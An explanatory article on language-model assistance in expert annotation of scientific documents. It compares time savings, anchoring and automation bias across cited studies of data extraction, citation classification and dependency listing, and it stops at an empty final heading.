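# Language model assistance in expert annotation of scientific documents: speed, bias and the protection of gold labels

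## What expert labels are and where a language model can enter the work

Annotation means recording structured judgements about documents, such as a category, an extracted value or a list of a paper's dependencies. When the documents are scientific papers, the annotators are usually researchers or trained graduate students, and their records are used in later work. Medical reviewers pool extracted numbers to estimate how well a treatment works. Scholars of science use labelled citations to trace how a field develops, and AI developers score their systems against expert labels. A gold label is a label used as the correct answer in such a test or calculation.

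Expert annotation is slow, and experts increasingly do it with the help of a large language model, which can process a whole paper and answer questions about it. This may save hours, but it may also change the labels. A gold label that partly reflects a model's output is less suitable for testing that model or related ones. How serious this problem is depends on the task and on when the annotator sees the output.

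### Three annotation tasks

A clinical trial can have more than one sample size, and the right one to record depends on the question. Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024), in *Collecting data*, a chapter of the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane's handbook for reviewers, warn that the figure relevant to a given result is "not always obvious". The largest trial in *Comparative Effectiveness of Digital Exercise-Based Interventions for Improving Balance in Older Adults*, a 2026 review, randomised 503 people, but only 226 supplied balance measurements at the end. The reviewers used 226 in their calculations because the trial's averages describe only those people. An annotator whose form asks how many people the trial randomised should write 503. Abstracts pose a smaller difficulty, since some give only the size of each treatment group. Courvoisier, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond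 human gold standards*, had pairs of reviewers extract the number randomised from 1,020 abstracts of rheumatology trials. A single reviewer's accuracy was 23 percentage points lower when the answer required addition.

Classifying a citation means deciding why one paper mentions another. Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field*, sorted nearly 2,000 citations into seven functions, including background, use, extension, and comparison or contrast. In one of their examples, a paper describes ImageNet as a large, widely used image database and cites its creators. On its own, this sentence looks like background. But the previous sentence introduces a new dataset that links German nouns to ImageNet's categories, so the paper builds on ImageNet and the correct label is use.

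Listing a paper's dependencies takes longer. The annotator starts from a contribution, such as an assistant that answers questions about images, and writes down the earlier contributions that made it possible. *SCIPATHS* (Chamoun, Chi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of such lists, includes an item only if the contribution could not exist in its claimed form without it. The list for the image assistant would therefore include an image encoder whose output lines up with text, but not a rival system that the paper merely outperforms. An expert needs 45 to 60 minutes to write one list.

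### Why the labels need experts

Each task requires knowledge that the paper does not spell out. Li and colleagues ask that people who extract data understand the topic, study design and statistics, and they prefer pairs from complementary disciplines, such as a methodologist and a subject specialist. Nishikawa and Koshiba (2024) point out in *Exploring the applicability of Large Language Models to citation context analysis* that citation labels often come from researchers or graduate students who have trained on the coding manual.

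Experts still make errors. In *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017) gathered six studies of extraction for systematic reviews, which collect and combine all the evidence on a question. In one study, half of the reviews contained errors. In another, extractors with little, moderate and substantial experience all had error rates of about one in four. The usual precaution is to have two people label the same item independently, after which they or a third person, the adjudicator, settle the differences. Jurgens and colleagues did this for every citation, and Cochrane requires independent duplicate extraction for trial outcomes.

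The precaution is worthwhile because a much larger result often depends on a small set of gold labels. Jurgens and colleagues trained a classifier on about 3,000 labelled citations, then used it to label 134,127 more from over 20,000 papers. In medicine, the errors carry over into meta-analyses, which statistically pool trial results. Mathes and colleagues describe a re-examination of 27 meta-analyses, 63% of which had an error in at least one of two sampled trials.

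### From reading to checking

To label the ImageNet citation, an annotator reads the paper, finds the sentences relevant to the citation, chooses a label, writes a reason and checks the finished record. The steps overlap, since annotators return to the text when they are unsure of a label, but a model can do something different at each step.

A language model can explain an unfamiliar term or summarise a method. It can also point to passages that may contain evidence, with mixed results. *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline* reports that public health reviewers found a custom extraction pipeline sometimes gave a manuscript's submission date as the study period, and sometimes reported subgroups of participants where the study described none. An annotator who opens the passage catches such errors quickly, but a relevant passage that the model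 leaves out is harder to notice. Results also depend on the input text. Bezerra and Amancio (2026) tested eight models on citation labelling in *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?*, and all eight did better with the citing sentence than with only abstracts or author lists.

A model can propose a label when the annotator is deciding, and it can turn rough notes into a clear justification when the annotator is writing. Li and colleagues advise recording the quotation on which a judgement rests. This matters more when a model words the justification, because the quotation lets a colleague check the reason against the source, however smoothly the justification reads.

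Checking has the best-documented benefit of these uses. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* notes that wrong or missing entries can survive duplicate extraction and adjudication. Courvoisier and colleagues ran eight small, openly available models over their abstracts, and a further reviewer looked again whenever at least four models agreed on an answer that differed from the gold label. For trial size, this happened with 45 abstracts. The further reviewer changed 18 of those labels, correcting errors that two reviewers and an adjudicator had missed, and the other 27 were false alarms. The further reviewer could read the models' justifications, so the corrections are assisted labels, meaning labels that a person finalised after seeing model output about the item. The check would also have missed any mistake that the people and the models shared.

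### How directly the help touches the decision

Explaining a passage is the mildest form of help, because the annotator still has to work out what the passage implies for the label. But an explanation can easily supply the label itself, as when an annotator asks a model what purpose the ImageNet sentence serves in the paper and the model answers that it provides background.

Having a model polish an annotator's written reason need not affect the decision, which has already been made, provided that the annotator rereads the result for claims that the notes did not contain. Having it check a finished draft for omissions is more intrusive because it invites the annotator to reopen the record. This is a form of draft-first review, in which people may consult a model only after recording their own answer. If the model looks only for missing items, its suggestions can only lengthen the list.

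In pre-annotation, the annotator sees a proposed label before choosing one. Karaca and Eravcı (2025) used something close to this in *A Large-Scale Dataset and Citation Intent Classification in Turkish with LLMs*. Academics and volunteers had labelled Turkish citations by hand, but they disagreed about which citations signal support for earlier findings and which signal conflict with them. The team then showed annotators predictions from GPT and Gemini models before the final decision, both to fill in missing labels and to settle cases without consensus. This was strictly pre-annotation only where an item had no label yet; where labels already conflicted, the prediction served more like a third annotator's label. Karaca and Eravcı later tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 models against the finished set of 2,650 citations, which raises the question of contamination, meaning that the gold labels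 depend on the kind of model under test.

In the most direct form of assistance, the model writes the label and a person approves it. For *MuISQA* (2025), a dataset of scientific questions, DeepSeek-V3 wrote the answers and five annotators verified them on screen. Each annotator reviewed 200 questions, 100 shared with other annotators and 100 theirs alone. If the model's answer did not fit the source text, they could load an empty template and write a new one. The model's answer is the default in this design, and for the unshared questions one person's approval made it final.

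### Saving time, changing labels, improving labels

Reports of assisted annotation often fail to separate whether the help saves time, whether it changes the labels, and whether the changes make the labels better or worse. A small trial in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) illustrates the problem. Two annotators reviewed a model's sentiment and emotion labels for 40 text fragments and corrected those they thought were wrong. They agreed with each other, and with the model, between 70% and 80% of the time. When the team removed the model's labels, agreement fell slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so the team restored them.

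The timing is only weak evidence about speed because it comes from two people who worked in a fixed order. The agreement figures provide very little evidence about label shift, the change in labels that comes from seeing model output, because two annotators can agree equally often with and without assistance even if both moved towards the model. Detecting a shift requires comparing assisted and unassisted labels on the same kind of item. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) set up that comparison with a control group that saw no suggestions and other groups that saw GPT-generated ones. In one condition, the suggestions were already highlighted on the form.

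A model's suggestion can shift a label towards the truth, as when it corrects a faulty sum in a trial's sample size, or away from it, as when it changes the label of the ImageNet citation to background. Telling whether a shift is an improvement requires reference labels made without the model's influence. The three annotators in *Citing Less Critically* (2026), for instance, labelled 90 citation sentences without seeing the model's labels. The answers to the three questions can also differ. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment in which model labels made annotators more confident and drew their decisions towards the model's, an effect known as anchoring, but did not make them faster.

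### Agreement and correctness

Agreement is how often annotators give the same label. For lists, Chamoun and colleagues compute it as the number of items that both annotators included, divided by the number that either included. For categories, the simple percentage can mislead because annotators often agree by chance when one category dominates. Suppose annotators A and B label each of 100 citations as either "background" or "use".

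| | B: background | B: use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: background | 75 | 10 | 85 |
| A: use | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 75 + 5 = 80 citations. But each of them answers "background" 85% of the time. Two people who handed out labels at random in those proportions would both choose background on 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of items and both choose use on 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%, which makes 74.5% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa takes the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible beyond chance:

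κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.22

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each annotator had used the two labels equally often, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60.

Nishikawa and Koshiba examined the work of two human annotators, who agreed on the purpose of 71.8% of citations, with a kappa of only 0.29. Trained annotators in *How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?* (2026) reached 0.596 on about 1,000 citations, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic that allows for varying numbers of annotators. Careful annotators disagree on this task, so part of any gap between a model and the gold labels reflects uncertainty in the labels themselves.

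Accuracy is the share of labels that match the gold label. Precision and recall are calculated for one category at a time. Precision is the share of items placed in the category that belong there, and recall is the share of items belonging there that the annotator or model found. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Nishikawa and Koshiba ran GPT-3.5, a model now many generations old, on 181 citations, 30 of which had the gold label "evidence". With the prompt that gave the most consistent results, the model assigned that label to 26 citations and was correct on 6. Precision was 6/26, or 23%, recall was 6/30, or 20%, and F1 was 0.21. F1 was 0.78 for background, the most common category, and the model identified no citations correctly in the other three. Macro-F1, the unweighted average of F1 over all five categories, was therefore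 about 0.20, although accuracy was 62%.

Bezerra and Amancio tested much newer models. Their best prompts reached a macro-F1 of 0.62 on a benchmark with six citation categories and 0.76 on one with three, while specialised classifiers trained on labelled examples reached 0.70 and 0.85. All eight models were small, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the strongest current systems would do.

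The GPT-3.5 results also show that a model can be consistent and still often wrong. When run twice with the same prompt, the model gave the same label to 95.6% of the citations, compared with 71.8% for the human pair, but it was wrong on 38% of them. Labeling every citation as background would be perfectly consistent and correct 70.7% of the time, more often than the model.

Duplicate annotation catches errors only to the extent that the two annotators make different ones, and a suggestion that both see makes them more likely to make the same one. Suppose there are ten citations like the ImageNet one, where "use" is always the right label. Working alone, A and B each get seven right and make their mistakes on different items. They agree on four, and the other six go to an adjudicator, who can correct them. If both instead see a model's suggestion of "background" before deciding, and accept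 it on the same eight items, agreement rises from 40% to 100%, accuracy falls from 70% to 20%, and no disagreements reach the adjudicator. Shared mistakes also happen without a model. Courvoisier and colleagues found some among the errors left in their double-reviewed gold labels.

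## How much time assistance saves

Someone who extracts a trial's results by hand has to find each number, decide whether it is the right one and write it down. A language model can do much of the finding and writing, but then someone has to prompt it, read its answers and compare them with the paper. Assistance saves time only if this added work takes less time than the work it replaces.

### A time account

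Averaged over a project of N documents, the saving on each document is

saving = (searching + writing removed) − (prompting + reading + checking + correcting added) − (extra set-up time / N)

Suppose an annotator has to record 20 facts from a trial report (the times in this example and the next are invented). By hand, each fact takes 90 seconds to find and 30 seconds to write down, which makes 40 minutes. With assistance, a model fills in the form and links each value to a passage in the paper. The annotator spends 2 minutes uploading the paper and running the prompt, 30 seconds checking each value, and 2 minutes redoing each of the three values that are wrong. The total is 2 + 10 + 6 = 18 minutes, which saves 22 minutes, not counting set-up time.

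Most of that saving depends on the links. Without them, the annotator would have to search the paper to check each value. If each check took 90 seconds, the total would be 38 minutes and the saving only 2 minutes. Elicit, which sells an extraction tool with such links, says that when tools lack them, manual checking "eats up much of the time saved by using AI".

Assistance can lose time on the ImageNet citation from the previous section. By hand, an annotator reads the surrounding passage in 60 seconds, chooses a label in 20 and writes a reason in 40, for a total of 2 minutes. With a model, the annotator spends 20 seconds pasting in the passage and 20 seconds reading the proposed label and reason. Reading the passage still takes 60 seconds, because the annotator can't otherwise tell whether "background" is the right label, and choosing still takes 20. Editing the model's reason takes 15.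 The total is 135 seconds, 15 more than by hand, because the model saves 25 seconds of writing but adds 40 seconds of pasting and reading its output.

The annotator could finish in 40 seconds by accepting "background" without reading the passage. That would save a lot of time, but the label would be wrong. A time saving therefore means little unless the study also measured the accuracy of the finished labels.

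A more accurate model reduces the time spent correcting values, but not the time spent checking them. In the trial example, a model that made no errors would bring the 18 minutes down to 12, because the annotator would still have to check all 20 values. Error rates vary widely with the system and the material. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* (Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues, 2026), a case study in health economics, found that a commercial platform extracted 73% of items correctly and that a quarter of its cost figures were wrong. In a 2026 test reported in *General-purpose large language models can achieve physician-level accuracy*, Gemini 3 Pro got 99% of 2,250 values right, but these came from simulated hospital discharge summaries, which are much shorter than most papers.

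Set-up time is easy to overlook because it comes before timing begins. It includes defining the fields precisely enough for a model, testing prompts and learning the software. *EviStreams* (2026) presents a platform for assisted extraction and reports tests on four collections of clinical papers with three families of models. The field definitions affected quality far more than the choice of model did, so they are a poor place to save time. Human extractors also need definitions and a trial run, so only the extra set-up work should be counted against the time saved. If that extra work came to ten hours, the team in the example would recover it with the 28th report, and a review of 20 trials would lose time overall. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) describes a review in which people needed about a year to extract data from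 536 papers. A review like that would recover the ten hours many times over if the saving per paper were similar.

### Timed comparisons on scientific papers

The most realistic comparison comes from Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), who in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* followed six ongoing systematic reviews that extracted 9,341 data elements from 63 studies. In one arm, Claude made the first extraction and a reviewer verified it, while in the other, people did all the work. The teams used Claude 2.1, 3.0 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet, which are now several generations old. Assisted extraction was correct for 91.0% of elements and human-only extraction for 89.0%. The rates of major errors were also close, at 2.5% and 2.7%. Assistance saved a median of 41 minutes per study, or roughly 17 seconds per element, given an average of about 148 elements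 per study.

The 41-minute saving is the least certain of these figures, because Gartlehner and colleagues found it hard to track time consistently. Timing errors that affected both arms equally would make the size of the saving less precise but would not create a saving. But if reviewers tended not to log the time they spent on prompts or failed uploads, the true saving would be smaller. The two-point advantage in accuracy also calls for some caution, because errors tend to cluster within papers and there were only 63 papers. The confidence intervals, 90.4% to 91.6% and 88.3% to 89.6%, are about as narrow as they would be if all 9,341 elements were independent. The results support the view that assistance did not make the records worse, but they are weaker evidence that it made them better.

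Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, tested LEADS, a small Mistral model they had trained further on medical reviews. Of the 16 participants in their user study, only two, both medical researchers, did the extraction part. Each worked through 90 trial publications with four extraction tasks per publication, and saw LEADS's answers for a random half of the tasks. The average task took 83.3 seconds with those answers and 113.9 without, a saving of 27%, or about two minutes per publication. Accuracy was 0.85 with assistance and 0.80 without. The 720 tasks show fairly well how these two people worked, but with only two people the study is a poor guide to how much the saving varies from person to person.

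The same group reported a much larger saving for TrialMind, a pipeline that uses general models such as GPT-4. In *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), two participants each extracted data from five studies by hand and corrected TrialMind's output for five others. Correcting took 63.4% less time than extracting by hand, and accuracy was 23.5% higher in relative terms. With only ten extractions in each condition, one long or confusing paper could shift the average considerably.

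The percentage of time saved depends heavily on which manual work is the baseline, as an older experiment shows. *Creating efficiencies in the extraction of data from randomized trials* (Gates, Gates and colleagues, 2021) evaluated ExaCT, a machine-learning tool that predates today's language models. For most of 21 items, such as sample size or dose, ExaCT offers up to five candidate sentences and highlights the likely answer. Three experienced reviewers timed themselves to the nearest five seconds on 75 trials, and each used the tool only on trials they had not read before. Extraction by hand took 21.6 hours, and verification by a second person took another 10.7. Reviewing and amending ExaCT's output took 17.9 hours, which is 17% less than extraction by hand alone and 45% less than extraction and verification together.

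If ExaCT helps the first reviewer and the second still verifies everything, it saves 3.7 hours, which is 17% of the first reviewer's time and 11% of the pair's. If ExaCT replaces the first reviewer, so that one person's check is the only human work left, the saving rises to 14.4 hours, or 45% of the pair's time. But 10.7 of those hours come from dropping the second person's verification, a saving a team could make without any software. The tool itself saved only 3.7 hours, partly because its output needed so much correction. For a typical item, only 48% of its answers were fully correct.

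The four studies differ in how they measured time and in what they treated as the right answer.

| Study | Who checked the assisted output | How the study timed the work | Reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartlehner and colleagues | A reviewer | Time on task in live reviews, inconsistently tracked | A more thorough human extraction |
| Wang and colleagues, LEADS | The participant | Self-recorded, for each task | Reference values, which two further annotators compared with the answers |
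| Wang and colleagues, TrialMind | The participant | Reported for each study | Values from published reviews |
| Gates and colleagues, ExaCT | A reviewer | Stopwatch, from opening the form to the last check | None for the assisted records |

All four studies timed the person who checked the output, so none of them reports the model's running time as the total time. The ExaCT study's lack of reference answers is a serious gap, because nobody can tell whether the faster records were as accurate as the slower ones. Gartlehner and colleagues' reference is stronger, since adjudicators judged the data without knowing which method had produced it. An earlier version of the study, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, describes the standard as "enhanced human data extraction". The two methods agreed on 77.2% of elements, although their accuracy figures imply that both were right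 on at least 80%. In some disagreements, then, both answers must have been acceptable, which is common when a field asks for a description instead of a number.

### Which fields gain most

In the LEADS study, assistance saved the least time on study characteristics, such as the condition and the treatment, which a reader can usually find in the abstract. It saved much more time on trial results, which appear later in the paper, even though LEADS was less accurate on them. When annotators checked its unaided output, 57% of the results were right, compared with 66% of the study characteristics. The participants explained that even flawed output helped them quickly find the relevant part of the paper. Without it, they spent much of their time reading the paper through.

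Hospital records are even harder to search, and the pattern is clearer there. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (Neuse, Janssen and colleagues, 2026), four clinicians reviewed records with a median of 279 notes per patient. They extracted data from some records by hand and, for others, corrected the output of MedGemma 3, an open Google model. The median time to establish the date of diagnosis fell from 65 seconds by hand to 13 with the model. The study found no significant difference for smoking history and the type of bowel disease, which the notes tend to state prominently.

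Some of this saving may come from not searching for values that the model missed. The clinicians' software displayed only the values that MedGemma had found, so to catch an omission, a clinician would have to go back through the notes, which is the work that assistance is supposed to remove. Omissions are not limited to hospitals or to models, since missed items were the most frequent error in both arms of Gartlehner and colleagues' study. But an annotator who checks only the values on the screen will work quickly and leave the model's omissions in place.

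A model that suggests too much is easier to correct than one that suggests too little. Goel, Gueta and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Accelerate Annotation for Medical Information Extraction*, set up Google's PaLM 2 to favour completeness when it marked medications in discharge summaries, because their annotators could delete a label faster than they could add one. Experts took 12.0 minutes to correct a summary the model had labelled and 16.2 minutes to label one from scratch. The same is true of a list of a paper's dependencies. An expert can strike out a wrongly listed rival system in seconds, but must understand how the image assistant works to notice that the list lacks an image encoder.

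### Stated facts and judgements

A suggested judgement takes longer to check than a registration number, because the person has to weigh the evidence again, whereas the linked passage settles whether the number is right. One such judgement is risk of bias, which is whether a trial's design or conduct could have distorted its results. RobotReviewer, another tool older than today's language models, proposes a judgement and shows supporting sentences from the paper. *Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials* (Soboczenski, Trikalinos and colleagues, 2019) describes a randomised study of the tool in which systematic reviewers assessed four randomly selected trial reports. They took a mean of 755 seconds per report with RobotReviewer and 824 without, according to *Automation of systematic reviews of biomedical literature*, a survey of such tools. This is a saving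 of about 8%.

This is well below the savings for extraction in the LEADS and TrialMind studies, as the time account would predict, but the studies differ in both the kind of task and the age of the tool, so the comparison can't separate their effects. A current language model might explain its judgements well enough to save more time. Its judgements would also be easier to accept without rereading the trial, and any time saved that way would come from less careful work.

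Many fields that look factual require judgement. The right sample size for the balance trial in the previous section, for instance, depended on the question, and an annotator could easily record the wrong one. TrialMind often made this kind of mistake. Of its 76 errors on trial results, 36 were wrong values and 3 were inventions. Wrong values often arose where a paper described the same thing in several places, for example by giving the total number of patients who received a cell therapy and then reporting outcomes only for those with lung cancer. With a link to the passage, an annotator can confirm that the number is in the paper, but still has to decide whether it is the right one for the field. *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* (Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) compared Elicit's output with human extraction from 20 trials and likewise concluded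 that a person may need to complete fields such as the effect of an intervention.

Of the three annotation tasks in this reference, extracting numbers has the most to gain from assistance, provided that the numbers are hard to find and the form defines them exactly. Assistance saves little searching in citation labelling if the software already displays the sentence and its context. The time saved on dependency lists is harder to predict. They take a long time to write, so assistance could save a lot, but much of that time is spent working out what the contribution needed, which a checker also has to do.

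### What randomised trials can show

Random assignment guards against the assisted group having easier papers or faster reviewers. Arno, Wallace and colleagues, in *A randomised trial of integrated machine-learning for systematic review 'Risk of bias'*, described a trial of RobotReviewer inside Covidence, a widely used program for managing reviews. The published report, *Accuracy and Efficiency of Machine Learning-Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessments* (2022), examined whether assisted assessments were noninferior to human-only ones in accuracy and efficiency. A noninferiority trial tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Passing on efficiency would mean that the tool did not slow reviewers down by more than that margin, but would not by itself show that it made them faster.

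Elicit reports a randomised noninferiority trial of its own tool, in which the tool hallucinated, or made up, 1.0% of the data it extracted. The company says that this matched experienced human reviewers across 5,100 data points. Its announcement doesn't report time saved, and the hallucination rate is a poor guide to it because most of the errors that people have to correct are of other kinds. Wang-Silvanto and colleagues, for example, found no hallucinated data in output that was only 73% accurate. In *Evaluating the AI tool Elicit as a semi automated second reviewer* (2025), which covered 43 studies and 602 data points, Elicit was right 81.4% of the time and human reviewers 86.7%, which was not a statistically significant difference. At Elicit's rate, a person would have to find and correct nearly one value in five.

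Trials that compare assisted with fully manual work are difficult to arrange in working reviews, partly because teams that want the help do not want to work without it. In *Automating risk of bias assessment in systematic reviews*, the researchers planned to compare RobotReviewer with fully manual assessment, but neither of the two project leaders they approached was interested in a manual arm. They compared two ways of using the tool instead. That comparison can show which way reviewers prefer, but not whether either is faster than manual assessment.

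### Estimates and impressions

The largest savings in this literature are usually estimates. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) describes a pipeline built on the open model gpt-oss-120b. For an average disease, the pipeline screened 9,132 articles and extracted data from 395 of them in 20 hours, compared with an estimated 385 hours of human labour, which the paper calls a 19.3-fold gain in efficiency. But the paper also concludes that such models cannot yet replace expert judgement, and the 20 hours cover only the pipeline's running time. A full comparison would add the hours that experts would spend checking the extracted data.

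The survey that gives the 69-second saving also describes a review in which people spent almost 90 minutes per study assessing risk of bias, while RobotReviewer took about 8. This comparison is similarly flattering to the tool, because people assessed seven kinds of bias and RobotReviewer assessed only four. Makers' claims can be even harder to assess. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* quotes a claim that Elicit makes reviewing up to 80% faster and saves 16 hours per review. The 80% figure is a best case, and savings for a whole review may come as much from searching and screening as from extraction.

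Users' impressions are weak evidence of how much time assistance saves. Experts who assessed the gpt-oss pipeline's output consistently said that it reduced their workload by giving them something to correct, and Chamoun and colleagues describe model assistance with dependency lists as efficient without having timed it. These experts may well be right, but an annotator who opens a completed form immediately notices the typing it saves and can easily miss the added work, which comes in small pieces, such as a few seconds to reread a sentence or a minute to rule out a second sample size. Annotators may also overlook the hours spent on set-up if someone else did it. They can't extract the same paper for the first time both with and without assistance, so they have to guess how long it would have taken them alone. Less effort can also feel like less time, even when the work takes just as long.

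Outside data extraction, measured results are mixed. In an experiment by Choi and colleagues, annotators assigned topics to documents faster with a model's suggestions, but *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* found no speedup.

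## How a suggestion changes an annotator's decision

The suggestions that sped up annotators in Choi and colleagues' experiment also brought their labels much closer to the model's. This can happen for several reasons. Suppose a model has labelled the ImageNet citation "background" and the right answer is "use". The annotator may start from "background" and look for reasons to reject it, or accept it because changing it takes more work. The annotator may also trust the model, or never think of "use" because the form already has an answer. These causes call for different remedies. A warning might weaken an annotator's trust in the model, but it wouldn't make corrections quicker.

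### Checking someone else's answer

Statistical offices faced this problem long before language models existed. A census coder reads a description of someone's work and picks an industry code from a long list, and a second coder often checks the choice. In dependent verification, the second coder sees the first coder's code, whereas in independent verification the second coder chooses a code without seeing the first, and the office compares the two.

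*Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* (Lyberg, 1986) describes a test of dependent verification in Sweden's 1965 census. Three especially skilled coders independently recoded a sample of forms that had already been checked, and their majority answer counted as correct. For a person's relationship to the head of the household, an easy item, the original coders had made 19 errors in 1,147 cases, and the check had removed 53% of them. For industry, they had made 80 errors in 548 cases, and the check had removed 34%. These figures probably make the check look somewhat worse than it was, because a code counted as an error even when one of the three skilled coders had also chosen it. But *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012) reports similar results from the researchers' own experiments, in which coders who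 checked others' work missed at least half of the errors.

In the Swedish evaluations, checkers caught about 50% of errors, whether they were strong or weak coders. Lyberg concluded that the stronger coders should code first and the weaker ones should check. If weaker coders with a 20% error rate go first, 10% of the codes are still wrong after checking, compared with 5% if stronger coders with a 10% error rate go first. The same arithmetic applies when a model gives the first answer, so a better model may improve the finished labels more than a better checker would.

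By 1986, Statistics Sweden had largely switched to independent verification, which costs more and takes longer but finds more errors. Annotation projects follow the same reasoning when they ask annotators to record an answer before consulting a model. But independent coders can still make the same mistake. In one of Lyberg's examples, a diagnosis gets code 111, or 123 if a second diagnosis is present. Two coders who stop reading at the first rule will agree on 111 and outvote a careful colleague.

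### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) studied it in the annotation of sentence structure, where annotators usually edit the output of an automatic parser. They found a clear anchoring effect, and the edited annotations were of lower quality than those people made without the parser.

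Anchoring can change which errors annotators make without changing how many. In *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, Fort and Sagot (2010) had two annotators label the part of speech of each word in two sets of 25 sentences. The annotators first worked by hand and later relabelled the same sentences by correcting the output of automatic taggers. The table gives the percentage of words they labelled correctly.

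| | First set, by hand | First set, with a 96.4% accurate tagger | Second set, by hand | Second set, with an 81.6% accurate tagger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| Annotator 2 | 94.1 | 97.1 | 94.6 | 95.2 |

Annotator 1 had tagged parts of speech before and was the more accurate of the two. The better tagger barely changed Annotator 1's score, but the errors, which were fairly random when tagging by hand, now tended to repeat the tagger's mistake of labelling past participles as adjectives. With the poorer tagger, Annotator 1's score fell by 2.3 percentage points, or about 12 words, through mistakes so obvious that Fort and Sagot attributed them to a lapse in concentration. Both annotators said that they had concentrated harder without suggestions. The study is too small to show how common these effects are, with two annotators and about a thousand words.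 Practice is unlikely to explain the drop, since Annotator 1 had already labelled the same sentences once.

### Saving effort

It usually takes one click to accept a suggestion, while rejecting it means finding a better answer. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether this difference matters with 2,784 crowdworkers, who checked greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables, and with each table a value that was supposedly extracted by AI. The researchers had in fact written the values themselves and planted errors that imitated those of real language models. They scored only the last seven tables, in which four suggestions were wrong and three were right, using these measures:

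undercorrection = wrong suggestions accepted / all wrong suggestions

overcorrection = right suggestions rejected / all right suggestions

accuracy = (right suggestions accepted + wrong suggestions rejected) / all suggestions

Half of the participants had to type the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. As the effort explanation predicts, they rejected fewer suggestions than the other half. They accepted more wrong suggestions but also rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other half, and a regression that controlled for participants' characteristics showed no difference.

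The extra typing seems to have discouraged rejections in general, whether or not they were justified. With four wrong suggestions and three right ones, the effect on accuracy is

change in accuracy = (3 × fall in overcorrection − 4 × rise in undercorrection) / 7

so accuracy can rise even while people let more errors through. In most projects the model is right far more often than it was here, so fewer rejections would flatter overall accuracy even more. But the additional errors left in the labels would be the model's own, which is a serious problem if the labels are later used to test it. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another group correct the rejected ones, so that rejecting a suggestion creates no extra work for the person who does it.

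How often participants caught an error depended heavily on its type. They caught 82% of misspelled values, such as those with a wrong digit, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for which figures count. In another table, the suggestion was right, but recognizing this required knowing two ways to account for emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants handled it correctly. Because there were so few tables, some of these differences may come from the particular tables used. But the pattern makes sense, because a reader can spot a wrong digit by comparing two numbers, whereas the rule errors involved numbers that were in the report. The two sample sizes in the balance trial from the first section create the same difficulty.

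Offering some participants a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10% did not make them more accurate. The bonus was small, and trying harder doesn't help people apply a rule they don't understand.

### Trust in the source

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. About 1,200 of Beck and colleagues' participants had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI and automation a week before the task. Those with more favourable attitudes accepted more wrong suggestions. Sceptics rejected more correct suggestions but were still more accurate overall.

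This doesn't mean projects should recruit sceptics. Four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, which favoured people who distrust every suggestion. If 95% of the suggestions had been right, the sceptics' unnecessary rejections would have lowered their scores much more. Beck and colleagues raise a concern that applies to AI benchmarks. AI researchers probably view AI more favourably than most people do, so they may overlook more errors when they review a model's labels themselves.

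Participants' trust seems to have depended more on their existing attitudes than on what they saw during the task. Half of them saw three wrong suggestions first and the other half saw three correct ones, but the two groups did not differ meaningfully in how they treated the next seven. Ten tables may be too few for trust to change, though, and an annotator who works with the same model for weeks sees much more evidence of its accuracy.

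### A narrower search

A model's omissions are already hard to notice, and its suggestions can make them harder to notice. Fort and Sagot describe an earlier study of name annotation in text, which found that names already marked by software drew annotators' attention away from unmarked ones. This can also happen when people check human work. In experiments by Lyberg and colleagues, field workers who checked lists of housing units added only 81% of the missing units.

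A suggested list can also affect how many items people think of. Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, asked six analysts to list the topics in 11 school improvement plans, which principals write each year. Two analysts worked without the model and listed 15 topics. Two others first saw a language model's list of eight topics and also listed eight. The last two saw the model's list with a warning that it might bias them, and listed 11. The unassisted pair's topics were also more specific. All six analysts then agreed on a final list of 13 topics, including five that the model had missed, such as attendance.

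Only two people worked on each list, so these differences could come from the analysts themselves. But the task is much like listing a paper's dependencies, where the annotator doesn't know how many items there should be. If a model suggests eight plausible dependencies, the annotator can easily stop at eight.

### Experts who worked with a language model

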